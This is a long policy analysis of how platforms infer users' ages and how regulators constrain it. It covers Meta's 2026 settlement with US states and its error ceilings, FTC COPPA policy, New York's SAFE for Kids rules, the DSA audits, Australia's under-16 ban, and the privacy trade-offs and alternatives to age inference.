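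The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) made similar allegations in a complaint against TikTok. It said TikTok had searched profiles since about 2020 for phrases such as "4th grade" and "9 years old". Moderators spent an average of five to seven seconds on each flagged account during some periods, and could remove it only if it met strict criteria. Other moderators labelled videos as coming from a "Suspected Underaged User", but until at least October 2022 those labels never reached the team that could delete accounts. The department said millions of accounts were involved.

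The complaint also alleged that TikTok had an internal "grade level" rating that related behaviour in the app to a user's age, according to a summary by the law firm Ifrah Law. This allegation comes closest to describing a company that ignored its own age inference, but no court tested it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that TikTok settled for $400 million in August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing.

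Lawmakers could stop rewarding companies for ignorance by holding them responsible for what they *should* have known. The California bill that Mahoney assessed went further and dropped the knowledge requirement. She warned that this would give businesses a strong incentive to collect more data about everyone, and the civil liberties group ACLU California Action expected more profiling to infer ages. Mahoney suggested keeping the existing standard or adopting "knew or should have known", judged by factors such as the nature of the product and market research. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The "should have known" standard seems better than either extreme, since a company could often meet it with information it already holds.

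### Article 28(3) and the first European audits

Article 28(3) of the Digital Services Act is meant to limit the same pressure. It does not require platforms to process additional personal data to work out whether a user is a minor, so a platform that has never estimated ages can comply with the advertising ban without starting to.

Other parts of the Act, however, give platforms reason to assess users' ages. Article 28(1) requires platforms open to minors to take proportionate steps to protect them, and Article 35 lists age assurance among the ways very large platforms can reduce risks. The European Commission's guidelines encourage effective age assurance for high-risk services. Lueks and colleagues conclude that such checks are recommended, and perhaps politically expected, but not an outright legal obligation. Under the GDPR, a platform that relies on consent must make reasonable efforts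 to get a parent's consent for younger children, but it may have to process a user's data to learn whether it needs that consent.

A platform that already infers ages for advertising or safety can rely much less on Article 28(3), because using its existing estimates to switch off personalised adverts requires little or no additional data.

Auditors have not held platforms to that reading. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first independent audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the Act, covering August 2023 to June 2024. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the user's stated age. If the example user had registered as 20, Meta could have shown them personalised adverts whatever its model concluded, although in 2022 it had described a model for finding such teenagers. In the American case, Meta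 argued that even a stated age under 13 was not knowledge. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the standards differ, but both leave Meta with fewer users to protect.

YouTube's auditor, EY, reported that the platform categorised minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy" using various data sources, but published no error rates or method. EY also audited Meta, but tested one legal phrase in quite different ways at the two companies. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on Article 28(1) because the Commission had an investigation open. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so confidential annexes may contain more evidence. They also found that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests tended to reach negative conclusions, while unsupported claims of compliance passed.

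They propose testing platforms with simulated minors and adults, like the TikTok test accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot*. If the simulated minors' accounts list their real ages, the test will show only whether a platform respects a stated age. Testing how a platform handles an inferred age would require accounts that list an age of 20 but are used the way a 15-year-old would use them.

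## Rules that require age inference and limit its errors

The 2026 settlement between Meta and US state attorneys general sets a standard for how accurate an age estimate must be, which none of the laws on knowledge or advertising does. On 26 August, Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed to. Most of its obligations last ten years, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

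Press accounts differ on how many attorneys general took part in the Meta settlement. The California Attorney General's Office lists 51, from 47 states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas), the District of Columbia and three territories. Accounts that give 52 also count Texas, which reached its own agreement with Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. The often-quoted total of $18 billion also includes Texas.

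The deadlines run from 27 August 2026, the first business day after the judgment (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). Meta has a year from that date to apply an age assurance method to every user in the settling states. The method must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, and meet set levels of accuracy (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

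The agreement lets Meta choose its methods. Meta will probably rely on inference for most existing accounts, because it can run a model on them without asking every user for a selfie. It will probably use face scans and documents only for doubtful cases and appeals.

### Ceilings on missed minors

The agreement limits the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta wrongly identifies or predicts to be 18 or over. If Meta buys the method, the limit is 3 per cent for 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 per cent for 16- and 17-year-olds. If Meta builds its own, the limits are 7 per cent for the younger group and 14 per cent for the older group in the first year, falling to 5 and 10 per cent in the second.

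OpenAI's system reportedly missed about 12 per cent of minors on ChatGPT. If that rate were the same at every age, it would be within Meta's first-year ceiling for 16- and 17-year-olds but above the one for younger teenagers.

Buying a method also gives Meta some legal protection. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta is presumed to comply for users for whom it relies on a purchased method, provided that the method has a current third-party certificate and Meta runs it as the testers did. Meta must not interfere with the method or wilfully ignore conditions that make it less effective. Meta gets no such presumption for its own methods, which it must supervise continuously.

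Meta can't qualify for the looser error limits for in-house methods by copying a commercial product. Under a clause that EFF quotes, a method counts as commercial if its technology is the same as a commercial product's or functionally identical to it. A model that infers age from Instagram activity would probably still count as Meta's own, since no outside supplier has the same data.

### No ceiling for misclassed adults

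An adult Meta misclassifies as a teenager can appeal, but the agreement does not limit how often Meta may make that mistake. A method that classified every user as a teenager would meet every ceiling on missed minors because it would miss none.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, lowering the Twitter model's threshold until it missed only 10 per cent of minors would misclassify about 19 per cent of adults as minors. Missing only 3 per cent of minors would mean misclassifying about 38 per cent of adults, or some 3,500 of the 9,200 adults in a group of 10,000 users. Meta has far more evidence and should do much better, but it faces the same tradeoff.

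Meta has a commercial reason to avoid these errors, because an adult limited to two hours a day sees fewer adverts. This may well keep the number of errors down, but unlike a legal limit on the error rate, it doesn't assure a misclassified adult that the rate is reasonable.

Appeals can also expose users' identity documents, a risk that the ceilings don't measure. In October 2025, Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the supplier had used to review age appeals. The more adults a system misclassifies as minors, the more such photographs its owner or suppliers are likely to handle.

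### The model for children under 13

The ceilings cover only users who are actually 13 to 17, so a 12-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult doesn't count towards them. For younger children, the agreement instead requires Meta to develop, train and run initial tests on a prototype model within a year. Meta must report the results to an independent auditor, including how the prototype compares with Meta's existing methods.

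The accuracy requirement for this model is less strict. Meta must use its best efforts to match or beat the lowest false positive rate achieved by a qualifying commercial method. By analogy with the teenage ceilings, the false positive rate is presumably the share of under-13s whom the model classifies as older. The target will become stricter if commercial methods improve, but the "best efforts" wording leaves Meta room to miss it.

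At the end of the first year, Meta must set a "reasonably achievable" enforcement target for the second year and use the model on all its accounts covered by the settlement to help meet that target. It must explain any shortfall to the auditor, then repeat the process for the third year. Each year, Meta also certifies how many under-13 accounts it has acted against on each platform, and the auditor checks the count.

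A count of removals is easy to audit but is weak evidence of accuracy. Mistakenly removing a 14-year-old could still help Meta reach the target. The count could also rise because the model has improved, Meta has lowered the threshold or more children have joined. A useful audit would also have to estimate how many removed users were under 13 and how many users under 13 remained.

### Checks on friends, linked accounts and adults

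When Meta removes a child's account and reviews the child's friends, the users it flags should be more likely to be children than if it ran the same model on everyone. Suppose a model finds 70 per cent of under-13s and wrongly flags 4 per cent of other users. If 1 per cent of all users are under 13, only 15 per cent of those it flags will be children. Among the friends of a removed 11-year-old, of whom perhaps 40 per cent are under 13, about 92 per cent of those it flags will be children.

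The settlement also covers the account matching that the states said Meta had used for advertising but not for managing age. Every year, Meta must give the auditor data on how it designs and tests its "soft-matching" models and how well they work. This will make it harder for Meta to leave a match unused without outsiders noticing.

Meta must also keep monitoring the conduct of users it has classified as adults for signs that the result was wrong. This could catch a teenager who had an older sibling take the selfie check, or a child who has taken over a parent's account. Unlike on ChatGPT, adults can't end the analysis by passing a check once.

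### Why the model depends on a release of legal claims

A model needs examples of 10-year-olds' accounts to learn to recognize them. Meta would therefore have to keep data about the children it is supposed to remove, without the parental consent that COPPA requires. This could violate COPPA, which is the basis for part of the states' lawsuit.

The attorneys general dealt with this by giving up certain claims under COPPA and similar state laws. The release covers past and future use of children's data, but only data that Meta keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes under-13s. The states can still sue if Meta uses the data for advertising, marketing or the algorithms that choose what users see.

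Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on this release and on a policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main enforcer of COPPA. The FTC didn't sign the settlement and isn't bound by it. The agency issued the policy on 25 February 2026, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026), and says its commissioners approved it 2–0.

The FTC's COPPA enforcement policy statement says the agency won't act against certain services that collect, use or disclose personal information without first getting a parent's consent, if they do so to determine a user's age. The statement covers services for a general audience and those that attract children without being aimed mainly at them. Services aimed primarily at children must still treat every user as a child. The statement uses "age verification" for all tools that determine age, and a footnote includes those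 that infer it from "various signals".

A service must meet six conditions:

- It uses the information only to determine age.
- It shares it only with third parties that it has taken reasonable steps to check, and that promise in writing to protect the information and delete it promptly.
- It keeps the information no longer than necessary and then deletes it promptly.
- Its privacy policy clearly tells parents and children what it collects.
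- It takes reasonable security measures.
- It takes reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to be reasonably accurate.

The service must also comply with the rest of COPPA, so checking a user's age can create new duties. In the FTC's example, a general-audience service whose tool identifies a user as 11 now has actual knowledge that the user is a child, and the policy doesn't excuse it from the resulting duties. IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* quotes Julie Dawson of Yoti, who hoped that 2026 might be the year this "paradox" began to resolve. Yoti sells age checks, so it would benefit if more companies felt safe using them.

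The policy suits checking one user's age better than training a model. Once a service has determined that an account belongs to a 10-year-old, the third condition suggests it should delete the data it collected for the check. Meta wants to keep children's data to recognise other children later. It could argue that this is still a use for determining age, but the statement doesn't mention training. The states' release addresses that use directly, but the FTC has made no equivalent promise.

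The statement is also temporary, since the FTC can withdraw it and it will lapse when the agency publishes final amendments to the COPPA Rule on age checks. A withdrawal would remove one of the two conditions Meta's prototype depends on. The states released only Meta and its related entities and people, so a competitor that trained the same model on the same kind of data could still face a claim from any of the 51.

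### What Meta must delete and what it may keep

Meta may keep data collected for an age check only as long as needed to determine the user's age status. It must then queue the data for deletion immediately and delete it within a reasonable period. The same rules apply to data that an outside supplier collects.

The agreement makes two exceptions. Meta can keep the under-13s' data it needs to develop, train, test and measure the new model. It can also keep a record of which check a user went through if it needs the record to protect the system or detect cheating, but must delete it within 90 days after that need ends. In both cases, Meta must store the data in the least detailed form that will work and can't use it for anything else unless the law requires that.

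The rule doesn't apply to a user's stated age or to the outcome of the check, such as "teen" or "adult", and the exemption doesn't limit how long Meta may keep the outcome.

The deletion rule also has less effect on inference than on other methods. Meta has to delete a selfie after using it to check age, but it keeps the follows and likes it uses to infer age because they are part of the account.

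The rules are less clear about the model's probability estimate. If a model gives a user a 70 per cent chance of being a teenager, that figure could count as data from the check or as its outcome. Deleting it would protect privacy a little, but the remaining label would look equally certain whether the model was 51 or 99 per cent confident.

### Annual tests and an independent auditor

An accredited outside organisation must test every age assurance method each year. A separate independent auditor, with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal messages, checks whether the company is carrying out the settlement. The auditor was due to start two months after the settlement took effect, in late October 2026, and will work until 120 days after its fifth final report. The agreement therefore provides for roughly five years of auditing, although most of Meta's obligations last ten.

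The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding, according to Bansal and Hendrix. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told them the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. The agreement does require a public summary, whose value will depend on whether it gives error rates by age and includes adults.

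Meta's test results and certifications may become public through other lawsuits. The settlement doesn't resolve claims by individuals or school districts, and ComplexDiscovery points out that those plaintiffs could ask a court for these documents. This gives Meta reason both to document its errors carefully and to worry about what the documents contain.

### The $5.3 billion incentive for other platforms

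About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment is due only if its competitors accept similar terms. The agreement names Snap, TikTok and YouTube, although Meta's public statement mentions only TikTok and YouTube. Each would have to limit teenagers' daily and night-time use, adopt binding age assurance for 13- to 17-year-olds that is at least as strict as Meta's, and undergo an outside audit lasting at least five years. They could do so under a settlement, under a law, or voluntarily with independent verification. Very profitable competitors would also have to agree to comparable payments.

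If all this happens, Meta must pay the extra money and tighten its limits on teenagers, cutting the default daily limit from two hours to one. The states therefore have a financial interest in spreading age checks to other large platforms. Meta has an interest too, since teenagers could otherwise move to a competitor with looser limits.

### New York's rule

New York has set its own error ceilings, which apply to more than one company. Under its SAFE for Kids Act, social media platforms need a parent's consent to give under-18s personalised feeds or to send them notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The state's attorney general published the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027, seven months before Meta's first deadline under the settlement. New York also signed the settlement, so Meta will presumably have to comply with both the settlement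 and the state's rules there.

The rules set standards for results and let platforms choose the technology (ZwillGen, *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*, 2026). This table shows the largest share of minors at each age that a method is allowed to misclassify as adults. The limits come from Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* and ComplexDiscovery.

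| Actual age | New York, % | Meta, bought method, % | Meta's own method, year 1, % | Meta's own method, year 2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and under | 0.1 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| 8 to 12 | 1 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| 13 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 14 and 15 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 17 | 15 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

Testers must certify each method every year. They measure how often it misclassifies minors and adults, and how often it gives no clear answer, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The reported error limits cover only minors misclassified as adults, but New York will also have a record of how often the reverse happens. Platforms must also offer at least one method, and one form of appeal, that doesn't require a government ID. This follows the legislature's intention in the New York State Senate's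 *SAFE for Kids Act*, which noted that many New Yorkers have no such ID.

New York's proposed rules also addressed companies that hold evidence of a user's age but don't look at it. According to Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids SAFE*, a platform would have actual knowledge of a user's age if it held data for commercial purposes that would reveal that age when run through an age assurance method. A platform that used viewing history to sell adverts could not claim ignorance just because it had never run an age model on that history.

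While the ceilings were still a proposal, the NYC Health Department (2025) welcomed separate limits for different ages but worried that error rates could vary widely by sex and ethnicity. An overall error rate can hide such differences. For example, if a method misses 11 per cent of 15-year-olds in a group that makes up a tenth of that age, and 1 per cent of the rest, it misses 2 per cent overall and meets New York's ceiling.

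EPIC (2025), a privacy group, wanted platforms to turn personalised feeds off by default and assess a user's age only when that user asked to turn them on. Platforms would base the assessment on data they already held. They would infer far fewer people's ages this way, though adults who wanted the feed would still have their ages assessed.

NetChoice, an industry group, objects to the final rules because it says every user must first hand over sensitive identifying information. That claim is too broad, because inference can use existing data and the law requires an alternative to government ID. It more accurately describes what may happen to adults whom a model can't classify.

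### Why the ceilings can't be ranked

New York looks stricter for younger teenagers and more lenient at 17, but the two sets of percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

New York sets separate ceilings for 16- and 17-year-olds, while Meta's 10 per cent limit applies to the two ages combined. A method that misses 8 per cent of 16-year-olds and 15 per cent of 17-year-olds meets New York's ceilings, but if there are equal numbers of each, it misses 11.5 per cent of the combined group and breaks Meta's limit. With the same equal numbers, a method that misses 4 per cent at 16 and 16 per cent at 17 averages 10 per cent, which meets Meta's limit but exceeds New York's ceiling for 17-year-olds.

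New York and the settlement also exclude different cases. New York's main ceiling excludes users who don't provide the requested data and those whose results are inconclusive. A second test uses the same percentages but includes inconclusive results. This matters because the rules sometimes let a platform presume that a user with an inconclusive result is an adult, according to PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*.

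Meta's error limits do not count minors who get round the method. Suppose that out of 1,000 15-year-olds, a system takes 16 for adults by ordinary error and another 50 fool it with an older sibling's face. Only the 16 count towards Meta's error rate, which at 1.6 per cent is well within its limits, but 6.6 per cent of these teenagers have adult accounts. New York separately requires a method to detect at least 98 per cent of attempts to get round it.

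KGI (2025), a research institute at Georgetown University, doubted that a numerical standard for detecting cheating would work. One difficulty is that testers can measure detection only for the tricks they think to try.

Inference also makes it hard to say what counts as circumvention. A 15-year-old might follow golf channels to mislead the model or because they like golf, and the follow list would be the same either way. If Meta could count such users as circumvention, its reported error rate would fall without the model improving, so the auditor will need to check how Meta separates circumvention from model error.

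### California and Australia

From 1 January 2027, California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act will apply a similar rule to personalised feeds and night-time notifications. A platform will need a parent's consent unless it knows, or has reasonably determined, that the user isn't a minor. Under the regulations proposed in the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, an age assurance method would have to be "reasonably effective" at identifying under-18s, perform consistently and produce measurable results. This standard sets no percentage, so it gives platforms more freedom than New York's but less certainty about whether a given error rate is acceptable.

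The proposal would make platforms publish a report on the methods and data they use to determine ages. Before deciding whether to take part, users could then learn that a platform relies on data such as their viewing history.

California would also let platforms rely on the age range that a user's device sends under another state law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. If the device signals that a user is an adult, the platform needn't make its own determination unless it has "clear and convincing" internal information to the contrary. A model's estimate could meet that standard, though a 60 per cent chance that the user is under 18 would probably not be enough, while a well-tested estimate of 95 per cent might be. Platforms that infer ages for other reasons would therefore have to decide when their model's estimate should override the device's signal.

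Australia's Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 also sets no numerical limit on errors. Since 10 December 2025, it has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms can't make government ID the only way to pass the age check, and must destroy personal information collected for the check after using it for that purpose.

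The Australian duty is harder to meet through inference than the American rules because of its age limit. A "teen" label covering ages 13 to 17 is enough to apply Instagram's teenage settings in California, but it doesn't show whether an Australian user is old enough to have an account.

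## Whether protecting minors justifies inferring everyone's age

Rules can limit the errors of age inference, but a platform still needs a reason to analyse every user in the first place. The usual reason is the protection of minors, which depends on four premises:

1. Minors face harms on social media that age-specific protections reduce.
2. A platform can apply those protections only if it knows which users are minors.
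3. Many minors misstate their age, so asking for a birth date isn't enough.
4. Inference finds these minors with less intrusion than documents or face scans.

Even if all four are true, the benefit to minors still has to outweigh the cost to everybody else.

### Whether the protections reduce harm

There is good reason to think that social media harms some minors. In spring 2026, Meta lost two prominent court cases over claims that its products had harmed young users, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). However, a verdict establishes liability, not how common the harm is.

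Whether age-specific protections help depends on the protection. Blocking strangers' messages to teenagers directly prevents some unwanted contact. Time limits and parental supervision are meant to change habits, which is harder. Lueks and colleagues cite an internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that in-app supervision tools had little measurable effect on compulsive use. Families chose whether to use those tools, so the study doesn't rule out a larger effect from limits that teenagers can't switch off.

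Some protections, such as a setting that every user gets, also don't require a platform to know anyone's age. ABC News says protections are of little use if Meta can't tell which users are children, but that is true only of protections that depend on age, such as a ban on under-16s or a time limit for teenagers.

### Accounts and use under Australia's ban

Australia's under-16 law shows in unusual detail what happens when platforms have to find minors. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, days after the law took effect, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. They had blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026. Meta says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the law's first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million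 teen accounts* (2026).

These figures are for accounts, not children. One child may have had several accounts, on the same platform or on different ones, and some of the accounts were inactive. Surveys are a better guide to how many children lost access. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator eSafety surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. It also surveyed 898 parents separately. The figures below cover the ten platforms that eSafety considers subject to the law, except those on parents' awareness, which cover social media generally.

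| Measure | Who answered, and when | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child has their own account | Children aged 10 to 15, Nov–Dec 2025 and Mar–Apr 2026 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Child used a platform in the past four weeks | The same children | 85.9 | 81.5 |
| Child has their own account | Parents of children aged 8 to 15, Jan–Feb 2026 | 49.7 | 31.3 |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | Parents of the surveyed children who had used it | 23.3 | 33.3 |

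Parents reported a much larger fall in account ownership than children did. The two surveys covered different ages, but part of the gap may exist because fewer parents now know what their children are doing. One parent told eSafety that their child had deleted the apps and then started using them again "sneakily behind our backs".

About 13 per cent of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards, and most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only 3 per cent of all the children had lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. A child can watch YouTube without logging in or borrow a sibling's account. A platform can't apply teenage account settings to a visitor who has no account, and its age model has little history from which to infer that visitor's age.

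The children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing did not change measurably. About 65 per cent said the law had not affected them, 20 per cent reported a negative effect and 12 per cent a positive one. These results are weak evidence against the protection argument, because most children who had accounts before the law still had them. The survey also had no comparison group of children not covered by the law, and it ended too early to detect slow changes.

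### Why children kept their accounts

Of the children who still had an account, 37 per cent said that it listed their age as 16 or over. That is about one in six of all the children surveyed, so false ages are common enough to matter. But the most frequent explanation for still having an account, given by 50 per cent, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children could give several reasons, and 18 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong.

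Inference might have found many of these children, but some platforms hardly tried it. eSafety reported in March that some had age models but chose not to use them for legal compliance. Others were still introducing models, some of which used very few signals, or had models that took months to flag an account with high confidence. The results are therefore better evidence of poor implementation than of how well inference can work.

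Platforms also did not always need to infer age. A parent said that their daughter's account stayed open even though it listed her real date of birth. At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age. The platform wanted to avoid shutting out older users, but the offer also gave 14- and 15-year-olds a chance to pass if a face scan overestimated their age.

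### Wrongful removals and enforcement

eSafety received some complaints that platforms had blocked people aged 16 or over, but said in March that this did not appear to be a widespread problem on any platform. That is mildly reassuring. It isn't a measured error rate, however, and platforms that check few people will wrongly remove few. If they become stricter, wrongful removals will probably rise.

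The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a case, it must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which requires evidence about the platform's systems. Showing that some children still have accounts isn't enough. In June, the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

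eSafety had hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of 2026. On 19 August, MLex (2026) reported that it had not yet begun proceedings for a civil penalty, though its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said enforcement action was likely. Its investigation was still open in December, according to Smalley (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million*. The law itself also faced legal challenges, with hearings due in November (EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported the dates).

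### Whether inference is less intrusive

Inferring age can greatly reduce the number of people who have to show their face or a document. At the Twitter model's error rates, a platform with 800 minors among 10,000 users would require checks from about 950 people rather than all 10,000, but it would miss 256 of the minors. Some platforms that lacked confidence in their age models instead logged out every Australian user and required an outside age check before letting them back in.

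Inferring age spares users effort, but it doesn't necessarily protect their privacy. A selfie shows a face at one moment and the company can delete it, while inference uses months or years of behaviour and may never stop. Lueks and colleagues call inference very invasive for this reason, and warn that it could make people accept surveillance as normal.

Their summary table gives inference and face scans the same ratings: low to medium assurance, medium to high side effects and low public acceptance, though in the text they rate the assurance of inference as low. They rate documents high on both assurance and side effects. These ratings don't support the claim that inference is less intrusive than a face scan, though it may be less intrusive than a passport check.

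The low rating partly reflects a lack of data, and a platform with good evidence could earn a higher one. Lueks and colleagues also say that inference is hard to evade and is the only method that might detect when a child takes over an adult's account.

Some experts have suggested using inference only to prompt a firmer check when an account's behaviour contradicts its stated age. This suits a method that is hard to fool but often wrong, but it works only if the next check is in fact firmer. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at a face scan, when good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old had a 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once. Repeated scans of one face aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower, but still higher than with a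 single attempt.

### Profiling adults to find minors

To find minors, a platform has to analyse all its users. If 8 per cent of them are under 18, 92 per cent of the people it analyses are adults, most of whom gave their true age. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that Meta's settlement with US states will subject all users to "invasive age assurance" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). EFF adds that adults get no direct benefit in return, such as better privacy or more control over their accounts.

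Platforms can reply that they already hold the data. YouTube records what people watch to recommend videos, so running an age model on the same records reveals little that YouTube couldn't already have worked out. Lueks and colleagues partly accept this argument. They advise against checking age at the moment of access because an outside checking company usually learns which sites a person visits, but they make an exception for platforms that infer age from their own data.

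The reply doesn't cover everything platforms do, though. Scanning photos for signs of childhood is a new use of them, and buying school or electoral records brings in data the platform never had. Holding data for one purpose also doesn't automatically justify using it for another.

A platform can intrude less on adults by starting with the least revealing evidence. EFF speculates that Meta might accept a Facebook account more than 18 years old as a sign that its owner is an adult. This check would settle many cases without analysing the owner's friends or tastes, and the platform could then run a behavioural model only on the remaining accounts. The check would sometimes miss a child using a parent's old account, but that may be a reasonable trade-off for sparing millions of adults the behavioural analysis.

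### The incentive to collect more data

Age models generally improve with more data, so a platform that must infer ages has a reason to collect more and an excuse to keep it. Lueks and colleagues also expect platforms to push visitors to create accounts, since a model can infer little about someone who browses anonymously. Strict limits on error rates could add to the pressure to collect data. A company that misses 12 per cent of younger teenagers and must reduce that to 7 per cent can lower its threshold and restrict more adults, or it can gather more evidence about everyone.

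Defenders of age inference reply that the law can require the data to be deleted and forbid other uses of it. Such rules work fairly well for a selfie, but not for the follows and viewing history that platforms keep anyway. EFF also points out that Meta's settlement doesn't define the "reasonable period" within which the company must delete data, and that ordinary security standards don't eliminate the risk of a breach.

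Limiting the model's inputs would address this objection more directly than deletion afterwards. A rule could let a platform infer age only from data it needs to run the service, and forbid it to collect more data for this purpose. The model would miss more minors or misclassify more adults, but regulators could at least see how much accuracy they were giving up for privacy.

### What teenagers may lose

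A child who loses an account may lose contact with relatives abroad or a group that helps them through an illness. Before the Australian law took effect, one teenager told eSafety that colleagues used Snapchat to swap shifts. About 44 per cent of the children expected the law to affect them badly, more than twice the share who later said it had. So many had kept their accounts that the smaller figure doesn't show that losing an account is harmless.

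Protections can be much milder than exclusion. Under the American settlement, teenagers keep their accounts. The night block and the two-hour limit don't apply to direct messages, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two-hour limit. Milder protections do less damage when the model mistakes an adult for a teenager.

EFF argues that even these restrictions can cut teenagers off from information. Meta has used its rules on restricted goods to justify removing posts about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity rules inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and self-examination. Meta already limits what teenagers see under such rules, but the settlement lets states enforce the restrictions, and EFF fears that an attorney general could press Meta to hide more material about sexuality or reproductive health.

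This objection is a good reason to define restricted content narrowly and to prefer limits on contact and notifications over limits on topics. It is weaker against inferring age to make accounts private or mute notifications at night.

### What each side says about the settlement

The attorneys general sued Meta over the design of its products, not over what users posted. California's lawyer argued in court that the company drew people in, kept them there, collected their data and concealed the damage, according to Fortune (2026). The states can fairly claim to have achieved something that voluntary promises had not. Meta can no longer drop its protections for teenagers when they become inconvenient, and an auditor will check whether the company identifies the teenagers those protections are meant for.

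Meta (2026) says it wants to protect teenagers even when they give an adult birthday. It argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, so TikTok and YouTube should adopt the same rules and app stores should supply verified ages. Those proposals would also burden Meta's competitors and shift work to Apple and Google, but Meta may still be right that teenagers move. In Australia, the share of surveyed children using Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent, and daily use of messaging services rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. eSafety cautions that the changes in which platforms children use may be ordinary fluctuations.

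In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says that treating children and adults differently is sometimes necessary. It welcomes the settlement's data minimisation, yearly audits and requirement that age checks work across demographic groups. Its main complaint is that Meta may continue using behavioural data to keep people on its apps. EPIC considers the feed without personalised recommendations the most significant protection against compulsive use, but teenagers have to opt in to it.

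EFF opposes the settlement altogether. It believes that requiring age checks entrenches Meta's surveillance, and it fears that states could use the data in criminal cases about abortion or gender-affirming care. EPIC and EFF agree that Meta collects too much data but disagree about whether audits and deletion can make age checks acceptable. No audit results exist yet to settle that disagreement.

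New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the settlement "real progress" but objects that it protects children too little. His state did not join it and won about $942 million from Meta in court. He told Gioino that he had hoped for a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors, and for stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. These protections would also depend on knowing who is a minor, so they would make accurate age checks more important.

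The disagreement also matters outside the United States. Geist (2026), a Canadian law scholar, thinks the settlement's age checks could become the de facto standard.

### Alternatives to inferring everyone's age

Several alternatives would need less information about users. The comparison below covers accuracy, the data needed and who gets excluded, which are the criteria that matter most for inference.

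| Approach | Accuracy | Data the platform needs | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age inference | Uncertain, and poor near an age limit | The account's history | Adults who behave like teenagers |
| Safer defaults for everyone | No age needed | None | Adults who must change settings |
| Phone or app-store signal | Depends on the age entered at set-up | An age range | Users of shared or unsupported devices |
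| Credential that proves only an age band | High when issued, but people can lend it | Proof of an age band | People without documents or a suitable device |

Safer defaults for everyone avoid the need to identify minors. EFF says that time limits, scheduled pauses, a chronological feed and control over autoplay would be useful to people of all ages. EPIC proposes that every user's feed rely by default only on preferences the user has expressly stated, and that adults opt in if they want a more engagement-driven feed. Defaults can't enforce a ban on under-16s, and they cost platforms more, since adults would probably spend less time on feeds that are less engagement-driven.

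An age signal from a phone, like the one Apple sends to Meta in Australia, reveals only an age range. But the app can't tell whether a parent entered the right age, or whether an adult set up the phone and gave it to a child. Lueks and colleagues nonetheless recommend this approach, because determined children can get round the more intrusive methods too. They warn that it would give Apple and Google more power and might cause problems for open-source systems. eSafety criticised some platforms for not accepting the available signals, even though those platforms had argued for years that app stores should do more to check ages.

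With a credential, a bank or government agency confirms a person's age once and puts a signed record on their phone. When a site asks, the phone proves mathematically that the record shows an age of, say, 16 or over, without revealing a name or birth date. A well-designed credential also prevents the issuer from learning where people use it and sites from recognising the same person by their proofs. According to Lueks and colleagues, the age wallet that the European Union is piloting in five countries doesn't guarantee this unlinkability.

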